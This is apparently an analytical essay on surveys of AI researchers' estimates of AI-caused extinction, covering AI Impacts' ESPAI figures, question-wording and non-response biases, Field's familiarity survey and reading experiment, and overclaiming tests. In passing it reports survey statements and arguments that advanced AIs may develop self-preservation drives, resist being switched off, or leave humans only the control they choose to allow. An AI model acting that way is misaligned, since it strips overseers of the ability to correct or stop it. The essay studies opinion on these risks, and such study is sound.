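- **General:** the chance that AI will at some point wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".
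- **Loss of control:** the chance of such an outcome because people are unable to control future advanced AI systems.
- **Within a century:** the chance of future AI advances causing such an outcome in the next 100 years.

The general question has no time limit or condition, so a respondent who thinks superintelligence is centuries away has to give an estimate that covers those centuries.

AI Impacts collected the answers to the 2024 round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The detailed figures below for that round come from the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the same number of respondents as Portfolio.

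| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 median is for "extremely bad" outcomes, while the later medians are for the general question. Even 2042, the earliest date in the table, would have fallen under the "more than 25 years" option in Etzioni's survey.

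One way to reduce the selection problem is to show an argument to people who had not gone looking for it, and the 2016 round came close to doing this. Respondents read an excerpt from Russell's case that highly advanced AI might be dangerous. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 70% of them said it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% thought working on it was less valuable at the time than working on other problems in the field. They were more skeptical of the argument for an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Half of them put the chance that this argument was broadly correct at 40% or less. The median respondent still gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so people could reject an intelligence explosion without dismissing the danger.

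AI Impacts also asked the 2016 respondents how much they had thought about when HLMI would arrive. The median risk estimates in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* combine all respondents, from those who had considered the subject for years to those who first encountered it in the questionnaire. Splitting the estimates by how much respondents had thought about it would show whether those who had thought more were also more worried, but not whether one caused the other. It also wouldn't show how well they knew the arguments, which Field tested in a separate survey.

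In 2023, 68.3% of respondents thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. It could therefore be accurate to report both that most AI researchers are optimistic and that many of them fear extinction, and both reports could describe the same people.

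The mean answers are much higher than the medians. On the general question in 2023, the median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Five people answering 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55% would produce the same median and mean. If the most worried person's answer rose from 55% to 99%, the mean would rise to 25%, but the median would stay at 5% because it is the middle person's answer.

The median doubled in 2024, from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, and few choose anything between 5% and 10%, so a small shift in responses can move the median from one to the other. AI Impacts also drew the two samples from authors who published in different years, so some of the rise could come from a change in who was surveyed rather than a change in opinion.

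Across the three direct questions combined, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered in 2024 gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar loss of power, and 26% gave at least 25%. Respondents were split on which pace of AI development would make them most hopeful, with 34% choosing a faster one, 29% the present one and 34% a slower one. Support for a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%, and 72% wanted more or much more research on AI safety.

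### How wording changes the answer

In the ESPAI, wording has its largest effect on dates. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. In 2023, the first group gave a 50% chance by 2047, and the second gave a 50% chance by 2116. In 2024 the dates were 2042 and 2098. These gaps are surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close.

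Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large. People asked about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, and thinking through these cases may have made full automation seem further away. The format of the question also affected the answers. People asked to name the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, on average, while for those asked to give probabilities for set years, it was 34 years away.

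*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, rightly cites the 69-year gap as a weakness of expert surveys. But it uses Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so readers can infer little about one survey's dates from the other's.

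Wording affects the extinction estimates less, but it still produced an inconsistency in 2023. The median was 5% on the general question and on the question about the next century, but 10% on the question about loss of control. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Psychologists have often found that people give a detailed story a higher probability than a broader event that includes it, perhaps because the story is easier to picture. Many of the researchers probably had no settled estimate before AI Impacts asked for one.

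In the 2023 survey, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the version of the question, so writers can choose which figure to quote. The 51.4% must come from the question about loss of control, because the other versions had a median answer of 5%, which means no more than half of their respondents could have answered 10% or higher.

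### People who did not reply

*Non-response bias* is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. A public event on AI risk at Harvard University provides an extreme example. The organisers asked the audience a question adapted from AI Impacts' general one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The questions differed somewhat, and the audience answered more than two years later, but much of the gap probably exists because people who go to a talk on extinction are not a random sample of any population.

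The ESPAI's respondents select themselves less strongly than this, but in 2024 they were still a small minority. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The 1,489 who answered a direct extinction question are about 7.5% of the addresses. If *a* is the share of them who gave at least 10%, and *b* is the share of everyone else who would have done so, then

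share of all invitees = (0.075 × *a*) + (0.925 × *b*).

Of the people who answered, 51% gave at least 10%, but the survey does not measure how many of the other invitees would have done so. The share among all invitees could be anywhere from about 4%, if none of the others would have given at least 10%, to about 96%, if all of them would have. Some of the addresses belonged to people who should not have been on the list. If such people were as common among those who did not reply as among those who did, the limits would be roughly 5% and 95%.

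These limits are so wide that they rule out almost nothing, but researchers would have to behave very strangely for the true share to be near either extreme. It is more useful to ask how much more likely worried researchers would have to be than others to answer the survey. The table shows the true share of worried researchers that would produce the survey's 51%, counting as worried anyone who would give at least a 10% chance.

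| Chance that a worried researcher replies, compared with the rest | True share who are worried |
|---|---|
| Three times as high | 26% |
| Twice as high | 34% |
| The same | 51% |
| Half as high | 68% |

For the true share to be as low as one in ten, worried researchers would have to be about nine times as likely to reply as their colleagues. This is possible, but it would be a remarkable difference among people who open a general invitation to a survey about AI. A true share of a third is much more plausible than a twentieth, and would still be a lot of researchers.

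When AI Impacts posted its 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader suspected that researchers who were unconcerned about AI risk had not bothered to open the survey, and suggested offering $100 each to a random sample of about 4,000. A member of the survey team replied that the invitation had not been specific about the topic, so it would have been harder for people to opt out because of their views on extinction. They added that the team had tried paying $100 the year before, and "if anything it lowered the response rate".

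*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the later journal version of the 2023 results, reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes it less likely that one part of the field dominates the results. But researchers can compare response rates only by traits they know for everyone on the mailing list, and they don't know the opinions of people who never replied. Some answers do vary with respondents' traits. In 2023, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did.

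The bias could also go the other way. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. Adding more company staff might therefore raise the estimates of risk, although a researcher can expect explosive growth and still think it will go well.

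Including company staff would not change the overall figure much. If they should make up a tenth of the sample but are missing entirely, and if 80% of them would give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, the share giving that answer would rise from 51% to 54%. Their absence matters far more to someone who thinks the people training the most advanced models know best, but that person should not want a representative sample of published authors.

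### The criticism of AI Impacts

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the 2023 survey to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity comparable to nuclear weapons. Critics of the movement say its interest in speculative futures draws attention and regulation away from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination and privacy violations.

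The link is a reason to look closely at the questions. People who worry about extinction are more likely to run a survey about it, and a researcher asked to put a number on extinction may give it more weight than they otherwise would. A respondent who considers the question silly can answer 0%, but might feel that a sensible person never says zero. Hardly anyone would answer 25% just to be polite, so this pressure is a more serious problem for the median of 5% than for the 26% of respondents in 2024 who gave at least 25%.

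Another complaint is that only part of the sample saw the best-known question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes similar to extinction: the one with five outcomes and one of the three direct ones. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for three of these four questions and 10% for the other. This is a good answer to the suspicion that a few dozen unusual people produced the result. But the same team wrote all four questions, so they could all bias answers in the same direction, and testing for that would require a survey by somebody else.

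### What researchers worry about most

Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Malicious use came up in 11% of answers, misuse in 10%, misinformation in 9% and jobs in 7%. Responsible AI UK calls this result "a clear corrective to the media hype" about extinction.

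This result counters the idea that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it does not contradict the ESPAI. Naming a top worry means ranking it against other worries, while estimating its probability does not involve that comparison, so the probability a researcher gives to extinction can't be inferred from the worry they name. A researcher who thinks AI is certain to flood the next election with lies, and 10% likely to end humanity at some point, can honestly name misinformation. Someone who puts extinction at 1% can honestly name extinction because it is so much worse than anything else on the list.

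The ESPAI produces the same ranking when respondents rate their concerns. In 2024, 83% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, 77% said so of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% said so of a powerful AI with badly set goals. These respondents came from the same sample that gave a median probability of 10% for extinction or a similar loss of power. If O'Donovan had asked them for their single greatest worry, few might have said extinction.

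The 3% also looks misleadingly low next to percentages from surveys with fixed options. People who write their own answers name dozens of different topics, so even malicious use, one of the most common worries, reached only 11%. Each topic's total also depends on how the answers were sorted. If a researcher wrote that terrorists might use AI to design a plague, the answer could count under malicious use even if the researcher feared extinction.

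Non-response is a worse problem for the UCL survey than for AI Impacts' ESPAI. About 4% of the people O'Donovan's team contacted for the UCL survey took part, compared with 15% for the 2023 ESPAI. Critics who reject the ESPAI for its low response rate therefore cannot use the UCL survey instead.

### A panel and two polls from 2026

In late 2025, the MIT AI Risk Initiative and MIT FutureTech ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's reasoning and then revise their answers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, its three rounds involved 272 experts from 37 countries, including policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed.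 With practical safeguards, they still put five risks above 10%, including dangerous capabilities, environmental harm and inequality.

The panel's threshold for a catastrophe was far below extinction, and Hurricane Katrina's financial cost alone would have met it. The 272 experts' final answers are also not fully independent, because each expert had seen the others' reasons. That loss of independence is worth accepting if the reasons are good, and because the experts were anonymous, they weren't tempted to agree with whoever was most famous.

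The news site Cybernews polled 103 published AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, during the public argument about slowing AI down. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article on the poll, reports that 39.2% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, 15.7% wanted to pause it and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. Even if the researchers had been a random sample, the 39.2% figure could be off by about nine points in either direction.

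The poll also shows that offering a list of options affects the answers. Cybernews asked respondents to choose the greatest risk of the next ten years from a handful of broad categories. Misaligned AI was chosen by 20.4%, human misuse by 37.9%, and structural effects such as concentration of power by 28.2%. In the UCL survey, where respondents wrote their own answers, 3% named existential risk. Misalignment and existential risk are different categories, and opinion may have shifted since the UCL survey, but some of the gap surely comes from the difference in question format.

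The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises their replies. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology were the most pessimistic, putting the chance at 60% to 80%. Olle Häggström has written and lectured about AI risk at Chalmers for years, so the three may not have formed their views independently. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak.

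A third group answered that nobody knows enough to make an estimate. A newspaper that reported a median would leave out some of the experts it had asked, because a median includes only people who gave a number.

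## Claimed familiarity and actual knowledge

People who worry about human extinction from AI often suspect that researchers who dismiss the risk have never studied the argument for it. Severin Field looked for evidence by asking 111 people how well they knew particular terms from AI safety and machine learning. The results, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, show that many AI researchers are barely familiar with the vocabulary of AI risk, but they are much weaker evidence that learning it would change anyone's mind.

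### Who answered Field's survey

Field ran the survey during a fellowship at ERA, an AI safety programme in Cambridge. It went by email to 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, plus about 100 doctoral students and roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts. About one in ten replied. Most of the safety researchers who took part came through the ERA fellowship, so they had chosen to work on AI risk before they took the survey.

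The groups were very small. Field reports that 66.3% were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% were others. These cannot be percentages of 111 people, because 9.3% of 111 is not a whole number, but they fit a total of 86 exactly, with eight safety researchers. Field's table of average opinions seems to include only seven safety researchers, since every average for that group is a whole number of sevenths. For example, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5, which is 11 divided by 7. The averages for industry fit 14 people.

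### The figure of 21%

Respondents rated their knowledge of eight terms on a five-point scale: "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well". Field took the four safety terms from literature reviews and the four machine-learning terms from Stanford courses, and chose some that most people in the field would know and some that only specialists would. The table shows the results for the safety terms. The middle column is 100% minus the other two.

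| Term | Never or only heard of it | Knew a little | Knew a fair amount or knew it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

The survey's most quoted finding, that only 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence, is a mistake that appears in both the abstract and the discussion. The 21% are those who said they knew the term fairly well or well. Another 16% knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The true figure is probably higher, because Field combines people who had only heard of the term with those who never had. Field makes the same mistake with coherent extrapolated volition, which at least 23% had heard of, not 8%.

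The corrected figures still show a gap. Among academics, 70% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and this result doesn't depend on the handful of safety researchers. With about 55 academics in the sample, the margin of error is around 12 percentage points either way. People interested in AI safety were probably more likely to answer, so familiarity among all NeurIPS authors may have been lower. Familiarity may also have risen since, because Field collected the answers before the public argument of 2026.

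People can know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43% of respondents had never heard of *empirical risk minimization* or had only heard of it. The term is the textbook name for choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training data. Anyone who trains a neural network does roughly this, so many of these experts were unfamiliar with the name of something they do at work. Similarly, 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% accepted something like instrumental convergence without being familiar with the term.

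### Tools and agents

Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements before and after a short reading. To write the statements, Field transcribed 42 interviews that the researcher Vael Gates had held with AI experts, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections, and reworded the nine most common.

Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews. Those who see AI as a controllable tool tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field finds that the first group knows fewer AI safety terms and wants artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Respondents who wanted AGI "soon" averaged 3.4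 out of 5 in agreement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

The evidence for these worldviews is that answers to some statements correlate with answers to others. They would also correlate if researchers were spread evenly from relaxed to worried instead of divided into two camps. Many respondents don't fit either description. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% agreed with both. Someone who thinks the danger is real but exaggerated could reasonably hold both views.

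### How much seven people can do

Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which means that about 5% of the variation in opinion is associated with familiarity. Knowing how familiar a respondent was with the term would reduce the typical error in guessing their opinion by less than 3%.

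Even this weak relationship could come almost entirely from the seven safety researchers. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else, so belonging to the group of seven alone has a correlation of about −0.4 with that agreement. If all seven rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence at or near the top of the scale, the correlation for the whole sample would be about −0.2 even if familiarity had nothing to do with opinion among the other respondents.

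Field also reports that only 15% of people who knew scalable oversight fairly well agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 41% of the rest. These percentages fit 3 people out of 20 and 26 out of 63. The seven safety researchers' average of 1.29 is too low for any of them to have agreed. If all seven were among the 20, removing them leaves 3 out of 13, or 23%. That is still lower than 41%, consistent with Field's description, but chance could easily produce a gap this size with so few people.

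The survey has too few people to show whether familiarity matters among ordinary AI researchers. The obvious check would be to recalculate the correlations without the seven.

### Does knowledge raise concern?

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature rather than disagreement with its premises. If so, sceptics who read more of it would become more worried. But people who are already worried have more reason to read it, which could produce a strong correlation between reading and worry even if reading never changed anyone's mind.

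Suppose that 30 out of 100 researchers are worried about extinction and 70 are not. If 60% of the worried and 10% of the unworried read the literature, 18 worried researchers and 7 unworried ones will have read it. A survey would find that 72% of readers are worried, compared with 16% of non-readers. The literature would look extremely persuasive, even though reading it changed nobody's mind in this example.

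A job can also cause both familiarity and concern. Someone who joins a safety fellowship learns its vocabulary within weeks and spends every day with people who think the danger is serious. Their concern might come more from their colleagues than from the arguments. Unpersuaded readers also tend to drop out (the selection by engagement described earlier), which would strengthen the correlation.

Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts than the others. A sceptic could therefore say that worry about AI comes from not knowing how AI works, with as much justification as those who explain scepticism by ignorance. Field's explanation is that concerned people are thinking about future superintelligent systems, not current ones. That may be right, but sceptics' gaps in knowledge could have an innocent explanation too.

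In one online exchange among effective altruists, a participant claimed that the more people know about AI risk, the higher their p(doom), partly because billions of people know nothing about it and put the risk at zero. The same person thought that developers at AI companies had strong incentives not to learn more, since doing so could make them feel guilty and threaten their salaries. A second participant replied that people who start from zero can hardly become less worried, so nobody can infer from their first reading what further study would do. The second participant also argued that worried people seek out the arguments, that safety organisations have their own reasons to present the case one-sidedly, and that the arguments are simple and widely known enough for most developers to have heard them.

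The critic's point about where people start is the important one for judging experts. People have to hear of a danger before they can worry about it, but an outsider choosing between a machine-learning professor and a safety researcher needs to know whether the professor, who has heard the basic case, would become more worried by studying the rest. Field's −0.23 doesn't separate first hearing of the danger from studying it further, because it covers everyone from people who had never heard of the term to people who knew it well. Field's results partly support both sides on the critic's last point, since about two-thirds of respondents knew at least a little about the alignment problem, but far fewer knew the more specific ideas.

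### A reading experiment

Random assignment can separate the effect of reading from the effect of already being worried, because chance decides who reads what. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four texts:

- An excerpt from "Myths and Moonshine", in which Stuart Russell summarises fears about alignment.
- An excerpt from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an influential warning by Bill Joy that mostly concerns other technologies.
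- An excerpt from "Situational Awareness", a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner.
- A WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the comparison.

Respondents then rated the nine statements again. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and people who read the WIRED article responded much like the others. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Field takes the small changes as a sign that experts have robust worldviews and may be defensive about them.

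The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and their opinions typically differed from the average by a little over a point on the five-point scale. If Field had simply compared final opinions, a text would have needed to move its readers about a full point more than the WIRED article did, the difference between "neutral" and "agree", for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Taking people's earlier answers into account would reduce the necessary shift, but probably not below half a point. The consent form said the reading would take less than five minutes, and few people change their minds that much in so little time.

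To have a good chance of detecting a shift of 0.3 points, a simple comparison of final opinions would need about 250 readers for each text. At Field's completion rate, this would mean inviting roughly 12,500 people. AI Impacts has sent more invitations than that for a single survey, so a large survey team could do this.

Reading a short excerpt is also a poor substitute for studying the subject. Raemon, the commenter who came to accept the case for AI risk over about four years, would probably have shown no change of opinion in this experiment. Field says the study did not measure whether any change lasted, so it would also have missed a respondent who thought about Russell's argument for a month and then changed their mind.

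### Why a rating is not a test

Field measured knowledge only through respondents' self-reports. Respondents did not have to define instrumental convergence or use it to explain anything. Someone who rated their knowledge as "fair" might have read three papers or only heard a colleague use the phrase.

Ratings also depend on what people think an expert is. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the 170 respondents, including 107 computer scientists and 20 philosophers, rated their own expertise from 0 to 9. They averaged 6.26 for technical work in AI and 5.85 for the survey's questions about when machines would match or surpass people and what would follow. They considered themselves nearly as expert on the long-run future of AI as on AI itself, although nobody had any way to check their expertise on its future.

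Psychologists can detect some inflated ratings of familiarity by asking about things that do not exist. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) describes a questionnaire in which respondents rate how familiar they are with 150 names, events, books and other items, 30 of them invented. Anyone who claims to know an invented item is *overclaiming*.

Paulhus and colleagues judge knowledge by how well a person tells real items from invented ones. If only recognised real items counted, someone could score very well by claiming to know everything. A questionnaire on AI safety using their method might contain 20 real terms and 10 invented ones, such as "divergent goal anchoring".

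| | Cautious researcher | Confident researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Real terms claimed | 14 of 20 (70%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Invented terms claimed | 3 of 10 (30%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Difference | 40 points | 10 points |
| d′ | 1.05 | 0.44 |

On a questionnaire like Field's, which had no invented terms, the confident researcher would look more knowledgeable. But this researcher claims invented terms almost as often as real ones, so the claims say little about what they know. The last row uses *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), a standard measure of how well someone distinguishes two kinds of thing:

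d′ = z(share of real terms claimed) − z(share of invented terms claimed).

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For the cautious researcher, z is 0.52 for the real terms and −0.52 for the invented ones, so d′ is about 1.05. For the confident researcher, the values are 1.28 and 0.84, so d′ is 0.44. A person who claimed familiarity with both kinds of term equally often would score 0.

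The size of the gap depends on how people make false claims. Suppose each researcher claims to know unfamiliar real terms as often as invented ones. The cautious researcher then knows about 57% of the real terms, only slightly more than the confident one, who knows about 50%.

In a preliminary study of 44 students, Paulhus and colleagues found that accuracy in telling real items from invented ones correlated at 0.48 with scores on an IQ test. The tendency to claim familiarity correlated at 0.40 with how much general knowledge the students thought they had, so self-ratings seem to reflect this tendency as well as knowledge. People who overclaimed on one topic tended to do it on others, and did so again when retested eight weeks later. Paulhus and Harms, in *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique*, later found a similarly strong link between accuracy and scores on two standard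 IQ tests.

The method would be easy to add to a survey like Field's. The University of British Columbia's *The Over-Claiming Technique (OCT)* describes a version with a five-point scale that starts at "never heard of it", much as Field's does. But *Vocabulary overclaiming* points out that the choice of invented items affects how many people claim them, and that claiming a real item doesn't prove that someone knows it. Both problems would be serious in AI safety, where people constantly coin terms from a small set of words such as "goal", "reward" and "oversight". A respondent might honestly confuse an invented term with a real one, or people might start using the invented term before the survey ended.

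Invented terms would also miss some kinds of misplaced confidence. *Teasing Apart Overclaiming, Overconfidence, and Socially Desirable Responding* (2019) used a sample of 798 people to compare several measures of the tendency to present oneself too favourably, and found that overclaiming was distinct from the others. Someone could correctly reject every invented term and still greatly overestimate how well they understood the real ones.

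These errors could bias Field's correlation in either direction. A safety fellow might exaggerate their familiarity with instrumental convergence because not knowing it would be embarrassing, while a sceptical professor could admit without embarrassment to never having heard of it. This would make familiarity and concern seem more closely linked than they are. Random errors in the ratings would make the link seem weaker. If half the variation in ratings reflected differences in knowledge and the rest was noise, a correlation of −0.23 with the ratings would imply one of about −0.33 with knowledge.

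### Confidence and knowledge in other disputes

Research on other scientific controversies shows that self-ratings can be badly misleading. For *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (2019), Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked 501 American adults how strongly they opposed genetically modified food and how well they understood it, then gave them 15 true-or-false questions about science. Stronger opponents scored lower on average but claimed to understand more. Among the most extreme opponents, those who knew least tended to rate their understanding highest. The researchers found similar results in France and Germany, and for a medical use of genetic engineering, but not for climate change.

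*Knowledge Overconfidence is Associated with Anti-Consensus Views on Controversial Scientific Issues* (Light, Fernbach and colleagues, 2022) extended this to seven issues on which scientists largely agree, and to Covid-19. Overall, the strongest opponents of the consensus again scored lowest on the tests and rated their own knowledge highest. Brown University's *People who disagree with scientists often overestimate their own scientific knowledge* (2022) reports that many people who said in July 2020 that they would definitely refuse a Covid-19 vaccine got questions about viruses and vaccines wrong but claimed to understand thoroughly how such a vaccine would work.

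*Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* found that people who thought they knew more were more likely to agree with scientists, both that modified food is safe and that humans are warming the planet. When knowledge was tested, people who knew more about modified food were more likely to agree with scientists about it, but people who knew more about global warming were less likely to accept that humans cause it. *Due deference to denialism* argues that political allegiance systematically predicts whether people reject established science, and that knowledge and rationality do not.

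Fernbach and Light could identify people who disagreed with the scientific consensus, but there is no consensus on whether AI will cause extinction. Both sides in the AI dispute could use Fernbach's results to call their opponents overconfident, and the studies can't show whether the people who overestimate their knowledge are those who put the risk near 0% or those who put it near 100%. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* (Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues, 2023) found that Britons with strongly positive and strongly negative attitudes both claimed to understand genetics well, but only those with positive attitudes were right. People at both ends of the AI debate may be just as sure that they understand it, and their confidence doesn't help identify which of them do.

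One method from research on climate opinion does apply to AI risk, and it can test what people know without first settling who is right. *Due deference to denialism* cites work by Dan Kahan on whether people could identify what climate scientists believe, regardless of whether they agreed. Climate sceptics with good scientific literacy did quite well, and people who rejected the consensus were no more likely to get these questions wrong than people who accepted it. An AI researcher could explain why safety researchers expect a capable system to resist being switched off, and then argue that they are wrong. A safety researcher could do the same with the best objections to that view. Collins's experiment with the gravitational-wave physicists used a similar idea.

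### Studies of people who know about AI

Recent studies of AI have compared people's self-ratings with test results, but not on existential risk. *Rethinking AI literacy education in higher education* found that students specialising in AI-related fields reported greater awareness of AI's risks than other students, but recognised fewer of them in practical scenarios. They were also more willing to use AI. The study is about responsible use, not extinction, but it is a good reason not to assume that technical training makes people better at spotting risks, or that people who say they are aware of risks will notice them. *Incoming Engineering Students' GenAI Literacy* gave 212 new students both a knowledge test and a self-rating scale. A study of AI researchers could use the same design with questions about existential risk.

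Using AI may also make people worse at judging their own performance. In an experiment reported in PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, people answered 20 reasoning questions with help from ChatGPT. They thought they had got about 17 right, but they averaged about 13. That was still about three more than people in an earlier study got without AI. Less skilled people usually overestimate themselves the most, but that pattern did not appear here. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, people who knew more about AI were more overconfident. The experiment tested how well people judge answers they got with help, so it is only weak evidence about how well AI experts judge their own understanding of existential risk.

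The gap between vocabulary and understanding may exist among safety researchers too. In 2026, a participant in the field wrote on an online forum that a large fraction of AI safety and governance fellows could not reconstruct the case for AI risk from scratch without appealing to authority. The writer had spoken individually with about 75 fellows from five programmes, including the one that supplied most of Field's safety researchers. The writer thought fellows absorbed the prevailing view, picked a project and never had time to examine the reasons for it.

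This is one observer's impression. The writer did not test anybody, had met mostly governance fellows, and admitted to fitting the description and perhaps projecting it onto others. But if the impression is even partly right, some people who would give themselves the highest familiarity ratings know the terms better than the argument. That would not make the argument wrong, since most people who accept that smoking causes cancer could not explain how it does. Their agreement would add little evidence, however, because such fellows would resemble Goldman's reflectors.

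Readers of the post disagreed about how hard the task is. One argued in a few lines that if people build something that makes their mental and physical work worthless, and can't understand what it is doing, they will keep only as much control as it chooses to give them. Another objected that the first reader's comparison with dogs and their owners goes too far, because people could still understand what was good for them if an aligned AI explained it simply. Anyone marking such answers would have to give credit for stating the argument accurately, whether or not they found it convincing.

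### The missing test

No published study appears to have directly tested what AI researchers know about the arguments for existential risk. Claims that sceptics are ignorant of these arguments, or that worried researchers understand them better, therefore rest on anecdotes and on self-ratings like Field's.

A fair test would require explanations as well as recognition. Respondents might have to explain why a system with a harmless goal could still try to gather computers and money, without assuming that it is conscious or malicious, and then give the best reason to doubt that real systems would do this. People from both sides could mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. The test should also cover how developers train models, since people who are worried about AI may know less about that. Respondents could also rate their understanding before and after the test, because Light and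 his co-authors point out that people who try to explain how something works often discover how little they know about it.

The optional written answers in Field's survey show how hard the marking could be. One respondent, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, named the idea that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in films. This person might know that the serious argument doesn't require consciousness, or might reject the argument because they think it does. A marker would need to ask a follow-up question to find out.

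The test would also have to be supervised, because a researcher who had never heard of instrumental convergence could now have an AI agent write an excellent explanation of it. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) describes an online survey in which people rate their own AI expertise from 0 to 10 and write a short justification. The survey's designers intended it for people, but then used it to measure what AI agents can do.

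## Interviews, talks and debates: whether information changes minds

People who blame scepticism about AI risk on ignorance expect sceptics to become worried once they hear the argument. Vael Gates, whose transcripts Field later used, explained it to 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022 and recorded their responses. OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months later, so the interviews record what researchers thought before most of the public had an opinion.

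### The 2022 interviews

Gates picked 92 of the researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to two machine-learning conferences in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations, according to the project's website, *Interviews*. Most were early in their careers, and 38 were doctoral students. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which Gates published with 11 of the conversations, describes paid Zoom calls of 40 to 60 minutes with people who had answered a cold email. Gates laid out reasons to worry about long-term risks during the calls, rather than acting as a neutral pollster.

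Gates first asked whether AI would ever be able to do every human job, including a chief executive's. Thirty people said at some point that this would never happen, but nine of them also gave an estimate of when it might. Analysts checked four of those nine transcripts and found that the estimate came after the denial, so these people had probably revised their view as they talked.

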